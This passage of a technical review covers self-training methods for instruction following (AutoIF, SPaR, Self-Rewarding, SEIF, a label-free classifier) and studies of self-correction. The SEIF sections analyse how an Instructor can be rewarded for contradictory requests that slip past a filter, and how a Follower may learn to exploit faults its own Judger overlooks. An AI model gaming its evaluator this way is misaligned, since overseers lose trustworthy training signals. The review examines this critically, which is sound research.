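2. For each constraint, the model writes many candidate checkers. With each checker it writes three test cases, which are sample answers with the verdict that a correct checker should return.
3. Every checker runs on every test case. AutoIF keeps a checker if it gets more than half of the test cases right, and keeps a test case if more than half of the checkers agree with it.
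4. The model reads each surviving checker and describes in words what it tests. A small language model compares this description with the original constraint, and AutoIF discards the pairs that contradict each other, about 15% of them.
5. AutoIF attaches each constraint to 16 user requests from ShareGPT, and the model writes eight answers to each. An answer has to pass more than half of the checkers. The model then rates how well the answer fits the request, and AutoIF drops ratings below 8 out of 10. This removes hopeless combinations, such as a news article in two words.

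One of the constraints in the published data is "Keep your answer to under 50 characters total". Suppose the model writes three checkers for it. Two wrongly accept answers of up to 50 characters, and one correctly sets the limit at 49. The model also writes three test cases: a 20-character answer that should pass, an 80-character answer that should fail, and a 50-character answer that should fail. Only the correct checker gets the last case right, so AutoIF's vote removes that case, even though it is the only one that could expose the mistake. AutoIF then keeps the two faulty checkers because they get the other two cases right.

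The checker that Dong and colleagues print for this constraint mistakenly accepts 50 characters, but the answer printed with it has 42, so the mistake makes no difference there. Another checker is meant to test whether a five-line verse rhymes AABBA, but it compares only the last character of each line and looks for the pattern AAABB. It accepted a verse that doesn't rhyme AABBA because the first three lines end in commas and the last two in full stops. A vote among checkers catches mistakes that differ from one checker to the next, but not a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

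AutoIF can use its data in three ways. The first is fine-tuning on answers that pass. The second is DPO, which pairs a passing answer with one that fails every checker. The third is online DPO, in which the model being trained writes new answers and the checkers sort them into pairs. The table shows loose per-prompt accuracy on IFEval and the average FollowBench score. The Llama 3 70B row uses fine-tuning alone, and the other rows use online DPO.

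| Model trained | Model that wrote the data | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B Instruct | Itself | 80.4 → 82.3 | 62.9 → 67.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Itself | 83.8 → 85.6 | 60.9 → 66.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen2 72B Instruct | 43.6 → 46.6 | 52.3 → 56.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | GPT-4 | 43.6 → 59.5 | 52.3 → 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 26.1 → 43.1 | 11.6 → 49.9 |

The first two rows are the real test of self-training. Their IFEval gains are about 2 points, which is within the uncertainty for 541 prompts. Their FollowBench gains of 4.6 and 5.6 points are better evidence that the models learned something, and FollowBench includes soft constraints that no checker covered.

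The results with a teacher vary much more. GPT-4's data raised Qwen2 7B's IFEval score by 16 points and Qwen2 72B's data raised it by 3, though the two teachers' data worked about equally well on FollowBench. Dong and colleagues attribute GPT-4's advantage to its skill at writing code. But GPT-4 also wrote and rated the answers, so its checkers may not account for the whole advantage. A teacher with only 3 billion parameters raised Qwen2 7B's IFEval score to 46.0, nearly as high as Qwen2 72B did.

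Llama 3 8B gained so much on FollowBench partly because it started with no instruction training. Fine-tuning it on ordinary ShareGPT conversations, without any constraints or checkers, raised its score to 38.1. The same fine-tuning barely changed its IFEval score, which ended at 26.4, so the improvement on IFEval seems to come from AutoIF.

The vote and the other filters matter a good deal despite their gaps. With Qwen2 72B as teacher, training on filtered data raised Qwen2 7B's IFEval score from 43.6 to 46.6. When Dong and colleagues removed all the filters, the score rose only to 44.4, so unfiltered data gave less than a third of the gain.

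### SPaR: training on the model's own revisions

A program can't judge whether a response has a warm tone, so the model has to judge constraints of this kind itself. *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines this self-judgment with revision to address a problem with preference pairs. A model asked twice for a story that ends with a given sentence may write *Little Red Riding Hood* the first time and *Hansel and Gretel* the second. If only the second has the right ending, a DPO pair teaches the model to prefer that ending, but also to prefer *Hansel and Gretel*.

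The irrelevant differences matter because of how DPO computes its loss. The loss compares the log-probabilities of two complete answers, each of which is a sum over tokens. If two letters are identical up to the last sentence, the terms for the shared text cancel, and training acts only on the last sentence. If the letters have nothing in common, the update raises the probability of everything in the chosen letter, including its greeting.

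Cheng and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which a model has to write a letter a set number of times, such as the letter a 12 times, in capitals or lowercase. All the rejected answers were lowercase. In one set of pairs, the chosen answers were also lowercase, so only the count differed, while in the other set the chosen answers were in capitals. The model trained on the second set quickly learned to write capitals but learned less about counting. In a similar test with stories that had to start and end with given sentences, training on pairs made from two different stories left the model worse than before.

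SPaR makes closely matched pairs by having the model repair its own failures. One copy of the model, the actor, answers requests, and another, the refiner, judges and revises the answers. Suppose the actor writes the letter to Ms Okafor that offers "your money back". The refiner judges it several times and decides by majority vote that it breaks a constraint. The refiner then writes two revisions. One adds sentences about a refund and runs to 58 words, and the other is shorter but still says "money back". The refiner rejects both and revises each again. One new version shortens the 58-word letter to 47 words and keeps the word "refund", so the search stops.

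This search over a growing tree of revisions produces training data for both copies. The actor learns by DPO from the original letter and the final one. The refiner learns by fine-tuning on the successful revision, which cut the letter from 58 words to 47, and on its verdicts that agreed with the majority. The next round begins with the updated copies.

Before SPaR's self-play began, Cheng and colleagues used a stronger model to add constraints to existing requests. For models under 10 billion parameters, they also fine-tuned the actor on the stronger model's answers and the refiner on that model's verdicts and corrections. They then ran three rounds of self-play, each with 10,000 requests. The table follows Llama 3 8B through the process.

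| Stage | IFEval, strict per-prompt | IFEval, loose per-prompt | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.6 | 77.6 | 63.5 |
| After fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers | 73.4 | 75.4 | 66.8 |
| Round 1 | 75.8 | 78.0 | 67.5 |
| Round 2 | 77.1 | 78.9 | 68.2 |
| Round 3 | 78.0 | 79.9 | 68.8 |
| Round 3, also searching for revisions when answering | 79.5 | 82.4 | 69.4 |

Over the whole process, strict accuracy rose by 7.4 points and loose accuracy by 2.3. Much of the strict gain therefore came from fixing faults that loose scoring forgives, such as an extra opening line. The three rounds of self-play added about 4.5 points on both measures. The overall loose gain is smaller because the model's loose score had fallen just before self-play began.

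Llama 3 70B is a cleaner test of self-training because it was used in both roles without the preliminary fine-tuning. Its strict accuracy rose from 77.1 to 81.3, its loose accuracy from 83.7 to 85.6, and its FollowBench score from 70.8 to 74.3. These gains are close to AutoIF's for models of the same size.

Both the revised pairs and the tree search helped. Without the revised pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 2.6 points of strict accuracy and 3.1 points on FollowBench. Without the tree search, the losses were 2.0 and 1.7 points. On a measure of textual similarity, the revised pairs scored 0.90, only slightly above the 0.85 for pairs of independent answers, so the fairy-tale example probably exaggerates how much independent answers usually differ.

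The refiner also became a better judge. On LLMBar, which tests how well a model judges whether an answer follows its instruction, Llama 3 8B scored 53.8%, where guessing would give about 50%. The preliminary fine-tuning raised this to 65.5%, and the three rounds of self-play raised it to 68.3%. That is slightly above the 67.4% scored by GPT-4o-Mini, which had supplied the fine-tuning data. Almost a third of the refiner's judgments were still wrong, though the error rate may be lower on ordinary answers, because LLMBar includes many answers chosen to mislead a judge.

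### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding models

In Self-Rewarding, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model scores its own answers instead of revising them. It writes several answers to a request, scores each from 0 to 5, and learns by DPO to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The improved model then answers and scores the next batch, so it can get better at both. After three rounds, Llama 2 70B outperformed Claude 2 and an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness.

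The scoring prompt, which Ren and colleagues reprint in their paper on label-free training, is weak for constraints because none of its five points depends on a word limit or a keyword. An answer earns one point each for being relevant, addressing a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and being insightful and free of extraneous information. The letter to Ms Okafor could plausibly earn all five points whether it offered "your money back" or a "refund".

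Two groups have rerun Self-Rewarding on constraints, with modest results. In Cheng and colleagues' version, Llama 3 8B reached 74.1% strict accuracy on IFEval and 67.0 on FollowBench, hardly better than the 73.4% and 66.8 that SPaR's preliminary fine-tuning reached without self-play. Ren and colleagues found that the method raised Qwen2.5 7B's loose IFEval accuracy from 73.9% to 75.2%.

Meta-Rewarding tries to improve the scoring by having the model evaluate its own judgments as well as its answers. Suppose the model judges the "money back" letter twice, giving it 5 points for warmth and clarity the first time and 3 the second time because the word "refund" is missing. The model then decides which judgment is better, and training makes judgments of that kind more likely. This helps if the model can recognise the missing word as a good reason for a lower score, but at least one judgment has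 to mention it first.

Meta-Rewarding's extra step improved general helpfulness, raising Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 39.4%. It added little for constraints. In Cheng and colleagues' rerun, Meta-Rewarding scored 75.4% on IFEval and 67.3 on FollowBench, only 1.3 and 0.3 points above Self-Rewarding.

### Labels that come from how the answers were made

A model may not need to judge its answers if the way it produced them already indicates which ones meet a constraint. In a paper that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, Ren and colleagues built a training method on this idea. They call it label-free because no person or stronger model evaluates the answers.

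The method starts with 3,000 requests, to which GPT-4o adds up to five constraints each. It then splits each request into levels. The first level has only the first constraint, the second level has the first two, and so on. For the letter to Ms Okafor, the levels might be:

1. Write a letter of at most 50 words to a customer whose parcel is late.
2. Write the same letter, and include the word "refund".
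3. Write the same letter, include the word "refund", and use a warm tone.

The model answers the request at every level. Each new constraint $c_k$ then gives two training examples. The answer $o_k$, written with the constraint in the request, gets the label 1 for meeting it, while $o_{k-1}$, written one level earlier without it, gets the label 0. Here the third letter counts as warm and the second as not warm. These are pseudo-labels because nobody has read the letters to check them.

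A classifier $f(o,c)$, which reads an answer and a constraint, learns from these labels to estimate the probability that the answer meets the constraint. It starts from a small language model, and its training minimizes

$$-\sum_{k}\Big[\log f(o_k,c_k)+\log\big(1-f(o_{k-1},c_k)\big)\Big]$$

During reinforcement learning, the classifier scores only the soft constraints, and ordinary checkers score the hard ones. The reward is the average score over all the constraints in the request. For example, a letter that keeps to 50 words, omits the required word "refund" and scores 0.66 for warmth gets a reward of (1 + 0 + 0.66)/3, or about 0.55.

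The labels are often wrong, in both directions. Most models will apologise warmly to a disappointed customer without being told to, so the second letter may well be as warm as the third and still get the label 0. The third letter gets the label 1 even if the model ran short of space and made it curt. Some constraint types in the training data guarantee errors. Nearly every letter about a parcel obeys "No responses about political topics", whether or not the model was given that constraint. Another constraint asks for a five-character quotation of 1,000 words, which is impossible, yet the answer written for it gets the label 1.

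A little algebra shows why the classifier can learn something anyway. Suppose a share $p$ of answers meets a constraint when the request doesn't mention it, and a share $q$ does when the request includes it. If nothing else distinguishes the two sets of answers, the best classifier gives the answers that meet the constraint a score of

$$\frac{q}{p+q}$$

and the answers that break it a score of

$$\frac{1-q}{(1-p)+(1-q)}$$

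If half of the letters are warm without the request and 95% are warm with it, more than a quarter of the labels are wrong. But warm letters still earn a higher reward, scoring 0.66 against 0.09 for cold ones, and GRPO needs only relative scores. The method fails when the request doesn't change the answers. If $p=q$, as with the ban on political topics, every answer scores 0.5 and the constraint adds only noise.

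Ren and colleagues present two tests of the labels. In the first, three students ranked the answers from 50 requests by how well they met all five constraints, and their rankings matched the order of the levels almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.94). This test is easy to pass, because the students had to rank one answer above another even when the two seemed very similar. Ranking the third letter above the second for being slightly warmer would count as agreement, even though the second was warm too. In the other, more convincing test, a classifier trained on pseudo-labels reached 85.3% accuracy on held-out examples, compared with 86.1% for one trained on human labels.

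The table shows the full method's results for eight models. The IFEval score is loose per-prompt accuracy, and the CFBench and FollowBench scores are the share of requests where the model met every constraint. Models with "R1" in their names learned to reason at length from DeepSeek's R1 models.

| Model | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.6 → 65.2 | 22 → 29 | 34.6 → 39.0 |
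| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.9 → 78.9 | 47 → 52 | 55.1 → 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.4 → 85.0 | 59 → 63 | 65.1 → 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 → 83.0 | 34 → 40 | 53.8 → 57.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 42.3 → 58.8 | 17 → 20 | 22.7 → 26.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 61.7 → 71.7 | 36 → 42 | 41.7 → 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 74.9 → 83.7 | 55 → 64 | 51.2 → 57.6 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 79.7 → 87.1 | 66 → 68 | 60.4 → 63.8 |

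Every score rose. On five further benchmarks, which include long writing tasks and multi-turn conversations, 38 of the 40 scores rose, though the gains were generally smaller. The largest gains in the table are on IFEval, which has only hard constraints, and programs supplied the reward for those. To see how much the programs contributed, Ren and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen 7B with the classifier judging the hard constraints too, in place of programs. Its IFEval score was 67.5, down from 71.7 with programs but still 5.8 points above the untrained model, so more than half of the gain remained.

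Training on only the complete requests, without the easier levels, lowered scores by 4.0 points on IFEval, 2 on CFBench and 3.6 on FollowBench. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to sparse rewards, but the levels also turn each request into as many as five, so some of the drop may come from training on fewer requests.

The classifier agreed less well with human rankings than QwQ-32B, the judge from VerIF, but it was more than 100 times faster. With QwQ-32B scoring each constraint separately, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B reached 72.5 on IFEval, 46 on CFBench and 51.1 on FollowBench. With the classifier, it scored 0.8, 4 and 2 points lower, which are small gaps for that difference in speed. The largest gap is on CFBench, which has many soft constraints, where the classifier's scores matter most.

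One example suggests that the training teaches a model to follow constraints it could already identify. When asked for a poem with a title in double angle brackets, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas, a model listed all three constraints in its reasoning and then broke every one. After training, it listed them again and met them.

### SEIF: a model that also sets the difficulty

In all these methods the requests stay at about the same difficulty as the model improves, whereas *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) makes them harder. SEIF gives the model four roles. The Instructor adds constraints to a simple request, the Filter rejects requests that contradict themselves, the Follower answers, and the Judger decides which constraints the answer meets. The Instructor and the Follower start as copies of the same model and train separately. The Filter and the Judger are frozen copies of the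 latest Follower.

Let $A(x,y)$ be the share of the constraints in request $x$ that answer $y$ meets, according to the Judger. The Instructor's reward for writing $x$ is

$$R_I=\begin{cases}1-A(x,y) & \text{if the Filter accepts }x\\ 0 & \text{if the Filter rejects }x\end{cases}$$

and the Follower's reward for writing $y$ is

$$R_F=A(x,y)$$

Suppose the Instructor asks for a letter to Ms Okafor that has exactly three sentences, uses at most 50 words and includes the word "refund". If the Follower's letter meets two of these three constraints, the Instructor gets a reward of 1/3. The Follower would have got 2/3 if it had been its turn to train. If the letter had met all three constraints, the Instructor would have got nothing. The Instructor also gets nothing if it asks for a letter that is entirely in lowercase but includes "REFUND" in capitals, because the Filter should reject a request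 that contradicts itself.

In each round, the Instructor first trains with GRPO against a frozen Follower. It then writes new requests by adding either three hard constraints or five soft ones to simple requests from a pool of 5,120. The Follower trains on these new requests, and fresh copies of it serve as the Filter and Judger in the next round.

The table shows loose per-prompt accuracy on IFEval after each round. The last column repeats the scores of the label-free method, which Ren and colleagues had tested on the same five models.

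| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Label-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.6 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 47.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.9 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 76.9 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 83.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 74.9 | 76.4 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 83.7 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 79.7 | 81.3 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 87.1 |

All five models improved, mostly in the first two rounds. Three of them trained for two further rounds, but none of their scores changed by more than 0.3 points. Qwen2.5 7B reached 75.9 when its Instructor wasn't trained, so the harder requests that a trained Instructor writes account for perhaps half of the gain.

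The label-free method did better on IFEval in every row. The most likely reason is that it checked hard constraints with programs, while SEIF's Judger has to count words itself. Two models also trained for far longer under the label-free method, but Llama 3.1 8B and R1-Distill-Qwen 14B did not, and they still scored 4.6 and 3.7 points higher with it. On FollowBench, where judgment matters more, SEIF was ahead for two of the five models, Qwen2.5 7B (59.0 against 57.5) and R1-0528-Qwen3 8B (66.2 against 63.8).

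### What the Instructor learns to ask

The Instructor's reward is highest for a request on which the Follower fails completely. The Follower can't learn from such a request, because all its answers get the same reward of 0. So the reward doesn't quite lead the Instructor to requests at the edge of what the Follower can do, as Ren and colleagues say it does. A reward such as $A(1-A)$, which is highest when the Follower meets half of the constraints, would fit that aim better.

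The formula also rewards the Instructor for contradictions that get past the Filter. If two of three constraints contradict each other, the Follower fails at least one of them however good it is, so the Instructor's reward is at least 1/3 as long as the Judger detects the failure. The list of constraint types given to the Instructor even includes "contradictory constraints", with the impossible five-character quotation of 1,000 words as its example.

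This makes the Filter important. Without it, Qwen2.5 7B kept about a third of its gain on IFEval, ending at 75.4, and fell slightly below its starting scores on CFBench (from 47 to 45) and FollowBench (from 55.1 to 54.9). But the Filter judged only about 80% of requests correctly in a test of 400, half of which had contradictions that people had inserted. It may do worse on requests from an Instructor that is rewarded whenever the Filter misses a contradiction.

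Over the three rounds, the Instructor generated fewer simple constraints, such as sentence and paragraph counts, and more constraints on format, role and audience. For a request to describe a computer, its constraints at first required exactly five adjectives in lowercase. By the third round, they required 15 words in an enthusiastic tone, as bullet points, including "high-speed", "versatile" and "innovative", which is clearly more difficult. But in many of the published examples, the main change is from three hard constraints to five soft ones, so these examples aren't evidence that the Instructor became better at finding the Follower's weaknesses.

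### Less training in the later rounds

Ren and colleagues also varied how long the Follower trained in each round. The table gives the number of passes through the data in rounds 1, 2 and 3 and the resulting scores for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Passes per round | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 77.4 | 48 | 55.5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 77.1 | 50 | 57.7 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 75.8 | 49 | 55.9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 78.6 | 50 | 56.7 |
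| 1, 3, 1 | 76.7 | 50 | 56.5 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 78.6 | 51 | 59.0 |

They conclude that a model should train thoroughly in the first round and lightly afterwards, since heavy training on later requests may overfit the model to their peculiarities. The results support the second half of this advice better than the first. Three passes in every round gave the lowest IFEval score. But putting the extra passes last instead of first gave the same IFEval score and lost only 1 point on CFBench. The main evidence for putting them first is a 2.3-point advantage on FollowBench.

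Ren and colleagues also report the scores of 78.6, 51 and 59.0 as SEIF's main result for this model. Choosing the best of six schedules on the same benchmarks used for the final result makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

### A judge copied from the model it judges

The obvious objection to SEIF is that the same model serves as both Follower and Judger. If the Follower treats "your money back" as equivalent to the word "refund", the Judger may do the same, and then the reward can't correct the mistake.

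How much the Judger's errors matter depends on whether they are random. Suppose the Judger is right 74% of the time and its errors are random. A constraint that the letter meets then gets an average reward of 0.74, and one that it breaks gets 0.26. The difference is 0.48 instead of 1, so the training signal is about half as strong but still favors meeting the constraint. Suppose instead that the Judger always accepts "your money back" in place of the keyword. Letters with and without the keyword then get the same reward, and no amount of training will teach the Follower to include it. If the letters without the keyword happen to be better in some other respect, training will make them more common.

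Good evidence shows that such shared errors don't prevent improvement altogether. Programs score IFEval, so the Judger's errors don't carry over into the scoring, and Qwen2.5 7B still gained 4.7 points on it. Human raters who compared answers without knowing their source preferred the trained model's in 62.8% of cases and the original model's in 19.7%. Ren and colleagues also tried keeping the original model as Judger throughout, while still renewing the Filter. The trained model then scored 77.5 on IFEval, compared with 78.6 when the Judger was renewed each round. If copying the Follower's errors were a growing problem, renewing the Judger should have led to the lower score.

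Ren and colleagues also compared the Judger with human annotators on 400 requests. It agreed with them 73% to 74% of the time, with no decline over the three rounds. But all the answers in that test came from the original Qwen2.5 7B. By the third round, the Follower has spent two rounds learning to write what its Judger approves of, so its answers may contain exactly the faults that the Judger overlooks. They didn't have people check the Judger's verdicts on the current Follower's answers, which would have tested for this.

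In SPaR, Cheng and colleagues had several models revise 200 faulty answers, then used both GPT-4o and SPaR's final refiner to judge which revisions succeeded. GPT-4o gave the refiner and GPT-4o-Mini the same success rate, 79.0%. The refiner gave GPT-4o-Mini's revisions a success rate of 71.0% and its own 90.5%.

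## Can a model tell when its answer breaks a constraint?

To correct the letter to Ms Okafor without help, a model has to detect that the word "refund" is missing, decide to revise the letter, and write a new version that includes the word and still fits in 50 words. Papers on self-correction often report only whether the final answer improved, which doesn't show which step failed.

Suppose a model notices a share $n$ of its faulty drafts, agrees to change a share $a$ of those, and succeeds with a share $r$ of the changes. It then repairs

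$$n\times a\times r$$

of its faulty drafts. For Qwen3-32B on IFEval constraints, Yakovleva and colleagues' figures put $n\times a$ at 18% and $r$ at 62%. Perfect revisions would have raised the share of repaired drafts from 11% to only 18%, while perfect noticing could have raised it to 62%. A high rate of noticing is not enough by itself, though. A model that objects to every draft notices every violation, but it also puts every good draft at risk.

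### Noticing: when the answer is easy to check

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that models can review their own answers. It tests five models with no outside feedback. One task is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which a model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. A clause might require that either x1 is true, x3 is false or x7 is true. Finding a suitable assignment is difficult, but a model can check one just by reading off the values. The task resembles a request with many hard constraints that must all hold at once.

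Each model tried to solve 234 formulas. It then received its own answer back, with an instruction to check the clauses one by one and correct any errors. The last two columns give the share of all formulas on which the answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

| Model | First answer | After review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.62% | 64.96% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
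| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.68% | 82.91% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.64% | 93.59% | 17.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.63% | 92.74% | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.00% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |

Every model improved. Mistral Large corrected just under half of its wrong answers and made about 6% of its right answers wrong. The other models corrected more than half of their wrong answers and made fewer than 1% of their right answers wrong. If the models had just changed their answers often, they would have made many more right answers wrong, so they must have had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

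Models were much worse at this on other tasks. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a right answer to a wrong one in 13.25% of all cases and a wrong answer to a right one in 12.75%. It had first answered only 35% of the questions correctly, so the review made it lose more than a third of its right answers. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than half of its right answers. Accuracy still rose slightly, because these models had first answered only 10% to 17% of the questions correctly and so had many wrong answers to change. Many of their right answers were probably guesses that they could not recognise as right.

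Stav and colleagues tested whether ease of checking explains the difference by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 kinds of BBEH problem on how easy it is to verify an answer. The average gain from revision rose with this rating (rank correlation 0.65). Revision raised scores by 7.9 points on sorting words, which is easy to check, and lowered them by 4.3 points on recommending films, which is not. But the relationship is loose. Revision helped most on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, raising scores by 16.2 points, although the raters put these puzzles below the middle of the scale. The correlation was also not statistically significant for two of the five models taken separately.

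The study doesn't compare revision with other uses of the same computation, such as sampling several answers. Both prompts also didn't include the same instructions. The first requested an assignment that satisfies every clause, but only the review prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one at a time. Huang and colleagues found that Self-Refine's gain on keywords disappeared once the first prompt included the full instructions. Requesting the same clause-by-clause check before the first SAT answer might also remove some of the gain here.

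The tests also left out everyday writing constraints. The closest test was the word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words and away from others. Like a request for a warm letter, the game has no single right answer. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue 98.7% of the time, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models replaced their clues less often and scored slightly higher after revising.

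### Accepting a valid correction

A model may fail to correct a letter because it prefers what it has already written. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested for this by showing models a correction known to work. Guey and Bougault had models answer IFEval prompts and used the benchmark's checkers to find drafts that broke a constraint. For each draft, they generated small edits and kept one that fixed a broken constraint without breaking any other that the checkers covered.

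The model that had written the draft received the edit in the same conversation and decided whether to accept it. A different model received the same draft and edit in a new conversation, without being told who had written the draft. Neither model was told that a program had verified the edit. Each decision was repeated three times.

The models showed no sign of preferring their own text. Across 85 drafts, they rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to their own drafts and 20.4% of those to drafts by other models, a difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7). If they had preferred their own text, they would have rejected a larger share of the edits to their own drafts.

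The choice of comparison models affects this result. Models from all four families rejected their own drafts at similar rates, between 13.7% and 17.5%. The rates for outside models ranged from 8.8% on drafts by GPT-4o mini to 43.6% on drafts by Llama 3.3 70B, probably because some outside models were stricter than others. If every model had judged every draft, the study could have separated the effect of strictness from that of authorship. Guey and Bougault also used mid-tier models, because stronger ones leave few IFEval errors to fix.

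The test is also limited because all the edits were valid. A model that accepts any change would have a rejection rate of zero, so the test can't show that the models accepted the edits because they recognised them as corrections. The test also excluded constraints that need a lot of counting, such as a minimum number of words, because no small edit can fix those.

Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. In 38 of the 39 cases where a model rejected an edit to its own draft, the stated reason was a flaw in the edit. In one case, the reason was that adding a required name would spoil a limerick's rhyme scheme, which the checker doesn't test. The stated reason may not be what led to the decision, but the example shows how a correction can satisfy every hard constraint and still make the answer worse.

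### Why a model may overrate its own revisions

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, did find that models favour their own text. They measured how much a model overrates its answers. If $\hat q_i$ is the score that the model gives its answer to request $i$ and $q_i$ is the true score, the bias over $n$ requests is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat q_i-q_i)$$

One test asked for a text containing about 30 given words. The true score was 1 if every word appeared and 0 otherwise, and the model scored itself by listing the words it judged to be missing. About 2% of GPT-3.5's first texts were complete, and it easily found missing words. By about the fifth round of revision, 20% were complete, but its bias in favor of its own texts had risen sharply. The scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave themselves rose much faster than the true scores, which stopped improving after about five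 rounds.

A model doesn't have to favour its own writing for this to happen. Suppose 100 letters lack a required word, and each time the model reviews one, it overlooks the omission with probability $m$. If it notices, it revises the letter and restores the word with probability $c$. It stops when it finds nothing wrong. If it never objects to a letter that has the word, the share of letters that it eventually passes with the word still missing is

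$$\frac{m}{m+(1-m)\,c}$$

With $m=0.2$ and $c=0.5$, the model wrongly passes 20 letters at the first review. By the end, it has repaired 67 and wrongly passed a total of 33. The total grows because each review is another chance to pass a faulty letter, even though the reviews become no more lenient, and the model never rechecks a letter it has passed. Repeated revision can therefore improve the answers while making the model overestimate them more.

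A translation experiment gives more direct evidence that models prefer their own style. Xu and colleagues took 100 Yoruba-to-English translations by a separate translation system and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase them. The paraphrases scored lower on an automatic measure of quality, mostly because they were worse translations, but the models overrated them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals, and GPT-3.5 had overrated them by less.

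Such a preference could also affect training on a model's own scores. Llama 2 7B overrated translations by an average of 8.75 points on a 25-point scale when it scored one per sentence. When it picked the best of 32 by its own scores, it overrated the winner by 20.9 points. Methods such as Self-Rewarding train on the answers a model scores highest, which tend to be ones it has overrated.

Accurate outside feedback reduced the bias and improved the translations, and so did using a larger model, to some extent. Llama 2 70B's bias levelled off after five rounds, while the smaller versions became more biased with each round. All these models are old, and we don't know how strong the effect is in current ones.

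### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters who appears to have made an error. He inserted the same mistake either into the model's own unfinished response or into the user's message. For example, the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 could appear as something the model had just written or as something the user had said. If $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model goes on to reach the right answer, its blind spot is

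$$1-\frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from errors in its own response. The average for 14 models not trained to reason at length was 0.645. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial arithmetic to mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that include corrections reduced it by 76.0%. On grade-school maths, the fine-tuned model recovered from 36.3% of errors in its own response and 55.6% of those in the user's message, so its blind spot was 35%, down from 97%. Tsui traces the problem to ordinary training data, in which answers rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5%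 figure is a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026.

The test also differs from asking a model to review its answer. The model starts a new response when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is in its own response, it continues that response without being prompted to check for errors. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of apparent authorship from the effect of starting a new turn.

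The inserted errors were also not the models' own. In a separate test, Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message. Even when the errors appeared to be someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they must have been able to catch at least that many. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between inserted errors and natural ones. If a model treats "money back" as equivalent to "refund", presenting the letter as another person's work may not help much.

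### Repairing an answer after good feedback

A model may be unable to fix its answer even when it detects that the answer is wrong. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how many errors remained after models received feedback that was as good as the researchers could make it. The paper tested three versions of Llama, as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The questions came from nine sources: two sets of competition maths problems, two trivia sets, the general knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU Pro, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and two kinds of five-digit multiplication.

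After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error. It was given the right answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but a filter removed the final answer from its comments. The model then tried again with all the earlier attempts and comments in its context, for up to ten rounds.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. Jiang and colleagues compared the results with the accuracy an ideal model would reach by making full use of the feedback, after allowing for incorrect feedback. The best models stopped 15% to 25% below that level on the AIME 2024 maths competition and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. Claude solved nearly all the ordinary multiplication problems, but no model exceeded 20% accuracy when the numbers were in base 16.

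The explanations helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with them, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. But the models failed to correct many errors despite detailed comments. On multiple-choice questions, they often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options instead of trying the others.

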